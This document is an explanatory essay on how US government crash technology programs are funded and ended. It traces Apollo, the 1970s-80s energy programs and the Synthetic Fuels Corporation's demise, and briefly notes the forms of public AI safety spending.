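# Why Government Crash Technology Programs Get Cancelled, and What That Means for Public AI Safety Investment

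## What is a crash technology program, and how does a government end one?

A crash program is a government effort to reach a technical goal much faster than normal, with a budget and deadlines that political leaders set during a crisis. The best-known American cases are the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the Moon. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the United States tried something similar for energy and spent heavily on new ways to produce fuel and power. Most of that spending shrank steadily during the 1980s.

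Speed is expensive because engineers who cannot wait to learn which method works have to pay for several. The Manhattan Project's managers did not know whether enriched uranium or plutonium would be easier to produce, so they built plants for both. Planners first estimated a cost of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a Congressional Research Service report, gives the cost through 1946 as $2.2 billion. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check without knowing what the project was. Peacetime programs have to get their money through the ordinary budget, in public, every year.

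### How the money moves

Suppose a summer of blackouts frightens Congress into creating a Grid Storage Office and ordering it to build five giant battery plants in five years. Congress does this through an authorization, a law that creates a program or permits spending on it without supplying the money. The law authorizes $10 billion, and newspapers report a $10 billion program, but the office has no money to spend yet.

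Congress provides the money through an appropriation, a separate and usually annual law. The president proposes a figure, normally by early February. House and Senate subcommittees review it, and the two chambers try to agree before the fiscal year begins on October 1. Suppose they settle on $1 billion for the first year. Budget officials call this sum budget authority, which is permission to commit the government to spending.

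The office then signs a $400 million contract for the first plant. The contract creates an obligation, which the Congressional Budget Office defines as a legally binding commitment. The builder sends in bills as work proceeds, and by the end of the year the Treasury has paid $80 million. Those payments are outlays. It is therefore accurate both to call this a $10 billion program and to say that it has spent $80 million.

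The other $600 million is available only for a limited time. Agencies usually have to obligate their money within a set period, typically one year or several, and whatever they have not obligated by then lapses. An office that is slow to hire contract lawyers can lose its funds without anybody voting to cut them.

In the second year the office needs $3 billion to start on the next two plants, but Congress has not finished its appropriations bills by October 1. Since 1977 Congress has enacted every regular appropriations bill on time for only three fiscal years (1989, 1995 and 1997), according to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026). For fiscal year 2027, the House cleared a stopgap funding bill on September 1, 2026 that lasts through December 11, as Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*. In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was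 still releasing the last five of its regular bills.

Such a stopgap, called a continuing resolution, typically holds each agency at the previous year's amount until a set date, and occasionally for the whole year. If Congress cannot pass even that, or the president vetoes it, most of the affected agencies' work has to stop. An agency with steady costs can manage on last year's money, but a crash program is supposed to grow fast in its early years, so a late budget hurts it more than most of the government. The Grid Storage Office gets $1 billion where its schedule assumed $3 billion, and has to delay the contracts for the next two plants.

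In the third year a new president takes office and regards the blackouts as a fluke. The administration can ask Congress for a rescission, a law cancelling money already appropriated. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president sends Congress a special message and may withhold the money for up to 45 days. If Congress does not act by then, the agency gets the money back. By the White House's count, Congress enacted $9.4 billion of rescissions at the president's request in 2025. A president can also propose cuts to old appropriations outside that law, but cannot withhold the money in the meantime. The 2027 budget proposed $27.9 billion of these cuts. Impoundment, in which the executive branch delays or refuses to spend appropriated money, is more contested.

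Rescissions can cancel only money that an agency has not yet obligated, so the contract for the first battery plant is much safer than the program's unobligated balance. To get out of the contract, the government would have to terminate it and settle with the builder. Officials who expect their successors to oppose the program therefore have a reason to sign early, even if the design is not ready.

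A program often continues after its five-year authorization expires, because Congress may still appropriate money for it. Congress may also fund a program that was never authorized. But an authorization without an appropriation provides no money.

### Four endings

Ending a program can be the right decision. If the first battery plant catches fire and the second costs four times its estimate, Congress is right to stop before paying for a third. Governments end programs in different ways, some of which leave little trace.

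The clearest way to end a crash program is repeal, in which Congress passes a law abolishing it. Congress did this in 1985 to close the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which it had created in 1980 to back plants making oil and gas substitutes. A repeal is public, and its supporters have to win the votes to pass it.

A program can lose its funding without being repealed. Appropriators leave it out of the bill, or the president stops requesting money and nobody in Congress restores it. The authorizing law may stay on the books for years without funding. Supporters find this harder to prevent than a repeal, because they have to win an appropriation every year but can defeat a repeal by blocking one bill. Continuing resolutions help them a little. These stopgaps hold back a growing program, but they can also keep a threatened one funded at last year's level past the date when its opponents hoped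 to end it.

Slow starvation leaves both the law and the budget line in place. Suppose the director of the Grid Storage Office resigns and the White House nominates no successor. Engineers take jobs elsewhere and the office does not replace them. With fewer people to review designs or sign contracts, the office obligates less money, and some of its appropriation lapses. Critics can then cite the unspent money as proof that the office never needed it. No one has voted for this decline, and outsiders will miss it if they look only at appropriations instead of obligations and headcount.

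The last way a program can end is by surviving under a new name with a changed mission, as the Manhattan Project did. It officially ended in 1946, when Congress handed its work to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. In 1974 Congress folded the commission, including the old bomb facilities, into a new Energy Research and Development Administration, and gave nuclear regulation to a separate body. Three years later it merged that administration with about 50 other offices and programs to form the Department of Energy. An organization that began by building a weapon had become the center of federal research on all kinds of energy. Whether such a change counts as an ending depends on how much of the staff, money and old duties carried over.

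### What Apollo and the bomb had that energy lacked

Politicians who want a crash program usually invoke the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Stine put both beside federal energy research, with every sum in 2008 dollars:

| Program | Total | Average per year | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
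| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, peak years 1975–1980 | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

At its peak, energy research matched Apollo in dollars per year and exceeded the Manhattan Project. But its share of the economy peaked at about 0.1% of GDP, in 1980, compared with about 0.4% for each of the other two. The dollar comparison also makes energy spending look relatively high because it sets energy's six highest-spending years against all fourteen of Apollo's, including the low-spending years at the start and end. Apollo may also have cost more than the table shows. Stine used a NASA total of $19.4 billion in nominal dollars. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* arrives at $25.8 billion by counting ground facilities, salaries and overhead,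 which would widen the gap.

Still, $7 billion a year was a lot of money, so it is hard to blame the disappointments of energy research on a lack of money alone. Funding for all three efforts also rose quickly and then fell quickly. Stine looked for other explanations, starting with the threat each effort was meant to address. War and the Soviet lead in space had already convinced the public of the need. Jimmy Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war", but the danger was largely economic, and it eased when oil prices fell.

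The goals differed too. It is clear whether a country has built a bomb or landed people on the Moon and brought them back. Energy research had to diversify fuels, produce technologies that could cover their costs, and protect the environment, and these aims conflict. A plant that turns coal into motor fuel reduces dependence on imported oil but may still be dirty and unprofitable. Nobody could say when such a program would be finished or prove that it was on schedule.

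The most fundamental difference is who bought the technology. Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010), in *Technology policy and global warming*, argued against using either the Manhattan Project or Apollo as a model for climate technology. In an essay version for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Mowery and colleagues gave the main reason: government was "effectively the sole 'customer'" for the bomb and the Moon rocket. The agency that paid for the technology also used it, so a rocket that flew counted as a success whatever it cost.

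Getting an energy technology to work in this sense is only the first step. Utilities, factories and drivers then have to spend their own money on it rather than on equipment they already know. The first version of almost any complex machine is expensive and unreliable, while its older rival has had decades of use in which to fix faults and lower costs. Buyers also have to expect the new equipment to run for decades, and fossil fuel prices leave out the damage from emissions, which makes the older equipment look cheaper than it is. A government can build a plant that makes synthetic fuel, but that doesn't make anyone willing to buy the fuel at its price.

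Mowery and colleagues left open the possibility that public technology programs can succeed in markets. The American military was an early buyer of semiconductors and computers and paid premium prices for them. Manufacturers learned from filling those orders, costs fell, and by the late 1950s civilian sales were expanding. So a government customer can help a technology reach private buyers, provided there are private buyers who will want a cheaper version of it. Airlines wanted computers, as armies did, but they did not want the Saturn V, the rocket that took Apollo to the Moon.

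Having only one customer makes a crash program's success easier to reach and recognize, but once that customer has what it wanted, the program has nobody else to sell to.

### Apollo's budget fell before Apollo landed

NASA's total appropriation peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, and Apollo's funding peaked a year later. *Appendix H* of a NASA history of the Apollo spacecraft lists $2.97 billion for fiscal 1966, $2.92 billion for 1967, $2.56 billion for 1968 and $2.03 billion for 1969. Fiscal 1969 ended on June 30, so Apollo's yearly funding had fallen by almost a third before Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon in July 1969.

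Some of the fall in Apollo's budget was normal. The Planetary Society points out that spending on a large engineering project usually peaks during design and construction, then drops once the hardware exists. Apollo received its funding when it needed it, so a falling budget in 1968 does not by itself show that the program had lost support.

The cuts to everything planned for after the landing are much better evidence. For fiscal 1968, Congress cut $517 million from NASA's $5.1 billion request. President Lyndon Johnson, facing the Vietnam War and a growing deficit, did not resist, and spoke of the need "to distinguish between the necessary and the desirable." According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history of the lunar missions, Apollo itself lost 2% of its request. The Apollo Applications Program, which was to find further uses for the same rockets and spacecraft, lost 31%, and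 Congress eliminated funding for advanced mission studies. Another NASA history, *Years of Uncertainty, 1967-1969*, says Apollo kept its support because it was "a commitment made but not yet achieved," a reason that would no longer apply after the landing.

On August 1, 1968, almost a year before the first Moon landing, NASA cancelled further production of the Saturn V, as *On this day in space! Aug. 1, 1968* recounts. It had ordered fifteen of the rockets and flew thirteen. NASA had planned ten landings, through Apollo 20. In early 1970, with two landings done, it dropped Apollo 20 for lack of funds, and in September, after more cuts, it dropped two more missions. That year's Apollo budget fell by nearly half, to under $1 billion. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* attributes much of the drop to an expected slowdown, but the shortage still forced the cancellations. Six crews landed. In its 1973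 budget proposal, NASA wrote that the program had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required."

Apollo publicly achieved the goal Kennedy had set, on time, and still lost its funding. Success does not guarantee a program continued funding, and when the goal has a clear endpoint, success may be the reason the funding stops.

### Public spending on AI safety

Public investment in AI safety takes three main forms. First, governments fund institutes that carry out AI evaluation, which is structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The leading ones are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, which began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Second, governments fund public compute programs, which give researchers computing power for AI work that they could not otherwise afford. Third, they pay for specialists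 who know how to probe a model and for the tests those specialists build. An institute can lose these specialists and tests while keeping its name and budget line.

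## Why do crises produce programs too large to last?

After the oil shocks of the 1970s, and again in 2007, American presidents proposed building whole new fuel industries in about a decade. Hardly anyone in the fuel business had asked for programs that big. *Fueled by Crisis*, Hanna Breetz's 2013 MIT dissertation in political science, examines why presidents proposed them anyway. Breetz had set out to study how lobbyists shape energy policy, but the lobbyists kept telling her that the bills had surprised them. She then traced three plans through presidential archives, the papers of an oil company and two environmental groups, and about 90 interviews.

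### Bidding up and signing on

Political scientists usually explain a large policy change through the people who wanted it. John Kingdon described advocates who keep a favorite solution ready until a crisis supplies a problem to attach it to. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones put more weight on advocates who redefine an issue so that people who had ignored it begin to care. Paul Sabatier described rival coalitions of officials, researchers and lobbyists, and argued that a shock can help a weaker coalition overtake a stronger one. In all three theories, somebody who already works in the field has a plan and pushes it.

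Breetz's model starts with politicians instead. A long price spike frightens voters, who want action but have no firm view on what it should be. Congress responds with hearings and fairly modest bills. Then the White House announces a plan several times larger. If the public is still alarmed, Congress matches or beats the president's figure, because a smaller one would look timid. Breetz calls this "bidding up". The House and Senate also bid against each other, as do committees that want control of the issue. In 1979 a congresswoman told *The Washington Post* that voters wanted action on energy and "don't really care how much it costs", a remark recalled in Reason's *It's Alive!* (2009).

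Interest groups join late, after the big plan has been proposed, in a process Breetz calls "signing on". A group that only objects risks losing its place in the negotiations, so it bargains for a definition, an exemption or an extra program that it can present as a win, and stops fighting the main target. Some companies also assure Congress that the technology is ready, so legislators who doubt the target hear from industry that it is achievable.

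### The Energy Independence Authority, 1975–1976

Arab oil producers cut off shipments to the United States in October 1973, and by December the price of crude had quadrupled. The embargo ended in March 1974, but Nelson Rockefeller, Gerald Ford's vice president, spent much of 1975 promoting a government corporation to finance energy projects. A think tank he had founded suggested the idea in December 1974. Two months later Richard Parsons, a member of Rockefeller's staff, proposed letting the corporation borrow up to $200 billion.

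The amount then changed several times, with little analysis behind it. White House staff estimated that Ford's energy goals would cost $245 billion to $367 billion more than industry would invest, a figure they called a "crude approximation". In May, over dinner with a former Wall Street executive, Rockefeller raised the total to $220 billion. After talks with Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Rockefeller's team halved it. In August Frank Zarb, Ford's energy chief, suggested $75 billion. Rockefeller replied that $100 billion "would be reasonable", and Ford agreed. Zarb's talking points, now in the Ford Library, divided the sum into $25 billion of equity and $75 billion of debt.

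Rockefeller repeatedly warned Ford that rival politicians, including Senators Lloyd Bentsen and Henry Jackson, were about to announce similar plans. Ford's economic advisers fought the proposal. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, thought its main virtue was its political appeal. A federal task force had compared three levels of synthetic fuel production for 1985. It recommended starting with the lowest, 350,000 barrels a day, and warned that the highest, 1.75 million, might not be feasible.

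Ford announced the Energy Independence Authority in September 1975 to a cheering union audience, and Time compared it to the moon program in size and controversy. But the lines at gas stations had disappeared, and polls found that more than 70% of Americans no longer thought energy was a serious problem. The Senate Banking Committee held four days of hearings in 1976 and never sent the bill to the floor. Congress also turned down much smaller synthetic fuel programs, the last of them at $3.5 billion.

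Breetz concludes that a president can propose a program but needs a frightened public to win support in Congress. Party politics is a rival explanation, since Ford was a Republican facing a Democratic Congress, while Carter's synthetic fuels plan went to a Congress his own party controlled. The 2007 biofuel law is evidence against it, because a Democratic Congress took up a Republican president's plan. Three cases are too few to determine how much each factor mattered.

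### Synthetic fuels, 1979–1980

Jimmy Carter eventually sponsored a crash program for synthetic fuels, which are made from coal, oil shale or tar sands, but in the spring of 1978 he resisted adding money even for demonstration plants. Then the Iranian Revolution interrupted oil exports. World oil supply in early 1979 was only about 5% below normal, but drivers rushed to keep their tanks full, and by summer there were gas lines, truckers' strikes and some violence. Carter's approval rating fell from 45% in March to 25% in July.

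Congress had already started bidding:

| 1979 | Proposal | Money | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | House Banking Committee | $2 billion | 500,000 barrels a day by 1985 |
| June | Full House | $3 billion | 2 million barrels a day by 1990 |
| June | Bill before the Senate Energy Committee | $5 billion | Up to 15 demonstration plants |
| July | President Carter | $88 billion | 2.5 million barrels a day by 1990, including some natural gas |

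Two committee staff members set the first target at 500,000 barrels a day because the military used about that much oil. The House majority leader, James Wright, wanted a bolder target and quadrupled it to 2 million. The Congressional Research Service concluded that even with large subsidies, production could not exceed 100,000 to 200,000 barrels a day by 1990. The House passed the bill by 368 votes to 25.

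In June, Eliot Cutler, a lawyer at the White House budget office, wrote that the mood in Congress made any answer attractive, "even if it's wrong". He urged Carter to take the lead before Congress made expensive mistakes. A July 2 draft described a $40 billion agency that would produce 1 million barrels a day by 1990. Carter cancelled a televised energy speech planned for July 5 and spent ten days consulting visitors at Camp David, the presidential retreat. On July 15 he announced an $88 billion corporation, which would have cost more than the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined.

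Several officials later told Breetz that the $88 billion came from a forecast of tax revenue. Carter's main energy policy was to lift price controls on oil and tax the extra profits oil companies would make. Some in Congress wanted to return much of that tax to companies that drilled new wells. Promising the money to synthetic fuels gave the tax a popular purpose and some defenders. So the program's size depended heavily on the expected tax revenue, and much of the technical analysis came after the speech.

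Accounts differ on who designed the corporation. *The Carter Energy Plan*, a critique from the conservative Heritage Foundation, traced it to an Energy Department task force. Breetz thinks the Treasury probably drafted it, but acknowledges that the record is incomplete. In a later interview, James Schlesinger, the energy secretary, said he had not wanted the corporation and had persuaded Carter to lower a goal of 5 million barrels a day.

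Congress then scaled back the plan but kept its headline figure. The Senate rejected a $3.9 billion alternative and the next day approved a Synthetic Fuels Corporation with $20 billion to start and up to $68 billion later. To win votes, the bill's sponsors added $13 billion for other programs, including solar energy and alcohol fuels. Carter signed the bill on June 30, 1980.

"Signing on" fits this case less well than "bidding up" does. Oil companies, coal companies and environmental groups all preferred the $3.9 billion bill, mostly as a way to stop the bigger one. Breetz acknowledges that they never fully endorsed the corporation, but argues that they helped legitimize its goals. Exxon, for example, argued that the government should stay out because the technology was ready for commercial use, but this claim also made the targets look achievable.

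### Biofuels, 2007

By the mid-2000s oil prices were climbing again. A 2005 law created the Renewable Fuel Standard, which required refiners to blend set amounts of biofuel into the country's fuel, rising to 7.5 billion gallons in 2012. In January 2007 President George W. Bush proposed requiring 35 billion gallons of renewable and alternative fuel in 2017. Lobbyists, congressional aides and Energy Department analysts told Breetz they had no idea where the number came from, and one called it "plucked out of a hat".

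The high target for alternative fuel was part of a little-known plan. White House economists thought a gasoline tax was the best way to cut oil use, but the administration would not propose one. Benjamin Ho, who had just finished a doctorate in economics and had no background in energy, suggested a substitute. The government would require refiners to supply a large amount of alternative fuel and let them pay a fixed charge for each gallon they fell short. If alternative fuel cost $3 more per gallon than gasoline and the charge was $1, a refiner would pay the dollar. The rule would then work much like a gasoline tax, and the charge would limit the cost. The target did not have to be achievable, because refiners could always pay instead. Neel Kashkari, an aide to the Treasury secretary who was also new to energy, supplied the numbers and promoted the plan.

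Congress kept the target but dropped the $1 payment, and instead let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waive part of the requirement. The law it passed in December 2007 required 36 billion gallons of biofuel by 2022, including 16 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel. This fuel is made from grass, wood or corn stalks, and no company was yet selling it on a commercial scale. Environmental groups had opposed volume mandates, but they accepted this one after Congress added limits on greenhouse gas emissions from qualifying fuels. In the first few years, the EPA had to cut the yearly cellulosic requirement by as much as 97%.

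### How this kind of start weakens a program

Breetz studied how these programs began but did not analyze how they were run. The link between a program's origins and its survival is therefore partly an inference, though her evidence gives good reasons for it.

One reason is that unrealistic targets make ordinary progress look like failure. In 1979 the Energy Department drafted a schedule in which plants turning coal into liquid fuel would go from 25,000 barrels a day in 1985 to 1 million in 1990, though no American company had run such a plant commercially. A corporation that reached 100,000 barrels a day might have taught engineers a lot, but critics could have said it missed its goal by 90%. John Deutch, an Energy Department official who defended the plan before the Senate, wrote decades later that unrealistic goals "inevitably are reversed or ignored" and make the public more cynical.

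Breetz partly blames inexperience, since most of the staff who drafted these plans were lawyers and economists new to energy. They also worked in small groups outside the usual agency review, which gave specialists less chance to object. But expertise was available. The 1975 task force had warned against a target of 1.75 million barrels a day, yet four years later Carter's plan adopted that figure for synthetic fuels. (The plan's headline figure of 2.5 million also counted natural gas from unconventional sources.) In 2007 the inexperienced staff had a coherent plan, but Congress undermined it by removing the payment that made the target safe. Better-informed drafters would have helped, but they would still have faced politicians who wanted a large target.

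These programs also began without a company or official committed to running them. The oil companies had the engineers and capital to build synthetic fuel plants but opposed the corporation. Coal companies mainly wanted to mine coal and sell it to power stations. Schlesinger, who had wanted a modest research effort, resigned shortly after Carter's speech. At a Senate hearing that month, Senator Donald Riegle asked repeatedly which official was in charge of the proposal and got several different answers. The corporation's strongest backers were politicians, and Carter lost reelection four months after signing the law.

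Finally, public alarm fades faster than engineers can build plants. The alarm after the 1973 embargo lasted less than two years, while the Energy Department's own schedule had the first coal liquids arriving six years after Carter's speech. Congress had sensibly held back $68 billion until it could see some results, but this left more than three-quarters of the promised money to a later Congress that might not be worried about oil. Congress abolished the corporation in 1985. The biofuel mandate had a similar start and has survived, so a program that begins in a crisis can last.

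### Crises that produced something better

Breetz chose these cases because each involved an enormous plan for alternative fuels. She studied synthetic fuels and ethanol, noticed that their histories looked alike, and added the Ford case late in the research. She defends this as a way to discover how something happens, and for that purpose it is reasonable. But it cannot show how often crises lead to bad programs, because it leaves out the crises that led to good ones. The model also needs testing on cases that were not used to build it.

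Her own evidence also makes her account less distinct from the usual theories. Rockefeller had a ready-made solution and looked for a chance to use it, much like the policy entrepreneurs Kingdon describes. In April 1979, three Washington insiders sent the White House and Congress a plan for a $200 billion synthetic fuels corporation. Some scholars think this plan prompted Carter's proposal, though Deutch dismissed it as inconsequential. So large plans had advocates, although the main industries and environmental groups were not among them.

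The 1973 embargo also led to programs that worked, and none of them depended on an unproven fuel becoming cheap. Congress quickly approved the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, which began carrying oil in 1977. In December 1975, while ignoring Ford's $100 billion authority, Congress passed a law that set fuel economy standards for cars and created an emergency oil reserve that still exists.

Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop Covid-19 vaccines, is evidence that crisis politics does not always produce waste. Congress bid up spending at the start of the pandemic, too, providing $8.3 billion to respond to the virus less than two weeks after the White House asked for $2.5 billion in February 2020. The administration announced Warp Speed in May and promised 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021, a target it missed by a wide margin. Yet regulators authorized the first vaccine in December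 2020, and the program became one of the clearest successes of the government's pandemic response.

Warp Speed differed from the energy programs in who designed it and who bought the product. Peter Marks, the head of vaccine regulation at the Food and Drug Administration, helped conceive it, and Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccine development at the drug company GSK, was its chief scientific adviser. Like the Manhattan Project, it paid for several approaches at once. It also paid companies to manufacture doses before their trials had finished, so that a successful vaccine would be available immediately. The government agreed to buy the doses, so the companies did not have to find customers willing to pay a high price.

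Timing also helped Warp Speed. Researchers had already spent years on the underlying vaccine technology and on related coronaviruses, so the program could produce results within a year, while people were still dying in large numbers and the public still wanted a vaccine. The Biden administration dropped the program's name in January 2021 but kept buying the vaccines.

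## Why did the Synthetic Fuels Corporation last only six years?

The 1980 law that created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation let it make new awards until September 1992 and gave it until 1997 to wind up its affairs. But it closed in April 1986 after backing four projects.

### Ten huge plants in seven years

The law set a national goal of 500,000 barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Hans Landsberg, an energy specialist at the think tank Resources for the Future, wrote in its magazine *Resources* in 1986 that a plant turning coal into 50,000 barrels of fuel a day would cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, use about 7 million tons of coal a year and employ perhaps 4,000 people. Meeting the 1987 goal required ten such plants within seven years, and none had been built.

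Congress wanted private companies to own the plants and the corporation to act somewhat like a bank. *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy* (Rothberg, 1983), a Congressional Research Service brief, lists the corporation's tools in the order the law preferred them: guarantees and purchase agreements, then direct loans, then joint ventures. Under a loan guarantee, the government repays the lender if the plant's owners default. Under a price guarantee, it promises the owners a minimum price for their fuel and pays the difference when the market price is lower. A price guarantee costs the government nothing until the plant produces fuel, but a loan guarantee can cost it a great deal even if the plant never runs.

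Suppose a plant produces 50,000 barrels a day at a cost of $60 each, and the corporation guarantees that price. The government pays nothing while oil sells for $60 or more, but if oil falls to $30, it owes $30 a barrel, which is $1.5 million a day, or about $548 million a year. Ten such plants, enough to meet the 1987 goal, would need almost $5.5 billion a year. The $60 price is realistic because the corporation was offering guarantees at about that level by 1983. It could commit at most $3 billion to any one project, which would cover the payments to this plant for about five and a half years at $30 oil.

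### A slow start

Senate Republicans refused to confirm Carter's nominees to the seven-member board, so in October 1980 Carter appointed five temporary members. They issued the first request for proposals in November, the month Carter lost the election. Ronald Reagan accepted their resignations in January 1981, and the new board had no quorum until October. Reagan declared the corporation operational in February 1982, about 20 months after Congress created it.

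The Energy Department had been running a temporary program to cover the gap, and before withdrawing, it agreed to back three plants. Union Oil got a price guarantee worth up to $400 million for a shale oil plant in Colorado. The oil company Tosco got a $1.1 billion loan guarantee for its share of Colony, a larger Colorado shale project led by Exxon. The Great Plains plant in North Dakota, designed to turn coal into natural gas, got a loan guarantee of up to $2.02 billion.

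Edward Noble, Reagan's choice as chairman, told Congress that the corporation would use "minimum government involvement". The board soon decided that the production goals would be hard to meet, and that it should instead support a few plants of each promising type so that private companies could copy the ones that worked. Landsberg thought the managers behaved like investment bankers, checking whether applicants were creditworthy when they should have been trying to learn about new technology. Rothberg saw the caution as a way to avoid expensive mistakes, but he expected only 8 to 12 projects and wrote that even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement.

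### Many proposals, few builders

The corporation received plenty of proposals, as a committee of energy lawyers recorded in the *Report of The Committee On Synthetic Fuels* (1984):

| Request for proposals | Closed or issued | Proposals | Result by early 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First general | Closed March 1981 | 68 | No award |
| Second general | Closed June 1982 | 38 | One award, two letters of intent |
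| Third general | Closed January 1983 | 48 | Three letters of intent |
| Western oil shale | Issued January 1983 | 6 | All rejected |
| Gulf Coast lignite | Issued April 1983 | 1 | Rejected, but talks continued |
| Midwestern and Appalachian coal | Issued June 1983 | 9 | Four still under review |

These numbers overstate the interest, because rejected sponsors often applied again. All six of the western shale ventures had applied before. A letter of intent was also a tentative offer that bound neither side. In January 1983 the corporation offered $41 million in support to a tar sands project in New Mexico, but withdrew the offer later that year because the ground held too little bitumen, the heavy tar the plant was supposed to process.

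The *Report of the Committee on Synthetic Fuels* (1982) noted that very few of the country's major energy companies applied. Some big companies joined projects but sought no support for their own share. The rules partly explain this. Sponsors had to show that they could not get credit elsewhere, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (1985). A company as rich as Exxon could usually borrow on its own, so the rule tended to exclude the sponsors most able to finish a plant.

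The big companies were also losing interest in building without help. In the spring of 1982 Exxon pulled out of Colony, which was to produce 45,000 barrels a day. Landsberg and his colleague Michael Coda reported in *Resources* in 1983 that the project's estimated cost had more than doubled from $3.5 billion and that its oil would have cost about $100 a barrel. The government then ended Tosco's loan guarantee. Ashland Oil abandoned a coal plant in Kentucky, and Sohio abandoned one in Wyoming. By December 1982 none of the first-round proposals remained.

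The corporation made its first award in July 1983 to Cool Water, a plant in the California desert that turned coal into gas and burned it to generate 100 megawatts of electricity. The corporation guaranteed the price of the gas, at a cost of up to $120 million, and the plant started up in 1984. The corporation then promised up to $620 million to a Dow coal gasification plant in Louisiana. Together the two plants would produce the equivalent of 9,500 barrels of oil a day, less than 2% of the 1987 goal.

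### Scandal and abolition

Victor Schroeder, the corporation's first president under Reagan, resigned from that post in August 1983. He was accused of, among other things, charging the corporation $25,000 for interest on his home, according to Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement*, published the following spring. His successor, Victor Thompson, lasted two months. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused a bank holding company Thompson once ran of underreporting its losses, and he had not told the other directors about the investigation. While on the board, he had also tried to sell shares in the bank to an oilman who was seeking subsidies from the corporation.

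Thompson's departure left the board without a quorum again, and replacements did not take office until December 1984. In all, the corporation lacked a working board for roughly a year and a half.

Members of Congress had been introducing bills to abolish the corporation since 1982, without success. In 1984 they began cutting its budget instead. The House voted 261 to 148 in July to allow amendments that would do so. In August it chose a $5 billion cut over a $10 billion cut by 236 votes to 177, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Cutting Synthetic Fossil Fuel Subsidies II* (1984). Late that year Congress also dropped the production targets.

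By 1985 environmental groups, which worried about waste and polluted groundwater, had joined fiscal conservatives in trying to take away almost all of the corporation's remaining money. The corporation still had powerful supporters. Jim Wright, the House majority leader who had quadrupled the synthetic fuel target in 1979, had defeated earlier attempts to abolish it. Tom Corcoran, who had sponsored an abolition bill as a congressman, now defended it as its vice chairman. But in June a House subcommittee voted for abolition without audible dissent, as the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Votes to Abolish Synfuels Corp* (1985) reported, and both chambers voted against the corporation over the next few months.

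In December 1985 the House voted 334 to 74 for a stopgap funding bill that barred the corporation from using its funds, according to the roll-call database Voteview. Congress cut off the money that month in a funding law, which Reagan signed. A law of April 7, 1986, reproduced in the U.S. Code, then banned new awards, discharged the directors and gave the corporation 120 days to close. It closed on April 18, and the Treasury took over its existing contracts, which the law protected.

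### Where the money went

The $88 billion came from a forecast of oil tax revenue, and the corporation never had access to most of it. The amounts fell at every stage:

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Maximum over the corporation's life | $88 billion |
| First installment authorized in 1980 | $20 billion |
| Appropriated and available by mid-1982 | $14.9 billion |
| Cut by Congress in 1984 | $5.4 billion |
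| Remaining in mid-1985 | about $7.5 billion |
| Awarded to four projects | about $960 million |

Sources differ on these sums. EBSCO's reference article *Synthetic Fuels Corporation* puts the 1984 cut at $7.2 billion. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes energy subsidies, says the corporation spent about $2 billion, which may include plants it inherited from the Energy Department. Either way, most of that money was committed rather than paid out. The Dow plant was not due to open until 1987, so the corporation closed before it could have paid any of the plant's $620 million.

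Congress cancelled the corporation's remaining appropriations and gave $400 million to the Energy Department for a three-year program on cleaner ways to burn coal. The rest was budget authority rather than cash, so cancelling it only reduced what the government might have to pay later. Rothberg had estimated that the corporation's projects might cost the Treasury $4 billion to $6 billion between 1985 and 1990.

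### What oil was supposed to cost

Forecasters in the Carter years commonly expected oil to reach about $115 a barrel by 1990, or at least $45 after adjusting for inflation, according to the Heritage Foundation. The table compares a steady climb toward $115 with the average price that American refiners actually paid for imported crude, which comes from federal energy statistics:

| Year | Steady climb to $115 in 1990 | Actual price |
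|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $34 | $34 |
| 1981 | $38 | $37 |
| 1982 | $43 | $34 |
| 1983 | $49 | $29 |
| 1984 | $55 | $29 |
| 1985 | $63 | $27 |
| 1986 | $71 | $14 |

If prices had followed the forecast, the plant with a $60 guarantee would have stopped needing a subsidy in 1985. At actual prices, it would have needed about $600 million that year and $840 million in 1986.

Oil prices fell most sharply after Congress had decided to close the corporation. Through 1985 oil had lost only about a quarter of its 1981 value, but the price halved the following year. Investors had already given up on synthetic fuel because they no longer expected oil prices to rise. By 1985 many analysts predicted that oil would cost less than $50 a barrel in 1990, while one recent estimate put synthetic fuel at $92.

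### Which cause would have been enough?

Oil prices did the most damage, more because they stopped rising than because they fell. Even if oil had stayed at its 1981 peak of $37, the $60 plant would have needed about $420 million a year in subsidies, and Colony's $100 oil would have been far too expensive to compete. Industry executives told GAO, Congress's auditor, that they had dropped projects mainly because world energy conditions had changed (*The Synthetic Fuels Corporation's Progress in Aiding Synthetic Fuels Development*, 1984). They also blamed a 1982 tax law that lowered the return on large construction projects, but they considered the corporation's financial tools effective.

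Low oil prices alone would probably have ended the $88 billion program. Congress had kept control of the last $68 billion, and a majority was unlikely to vote for it while oil was plentiful and the 1987 goal was far out of reach. But a smaller program could have survived. Price guarantees are meant to keep plants running when oil is cheap, and in 1984 the House still preferred to leave the corporation with about $8 billion.

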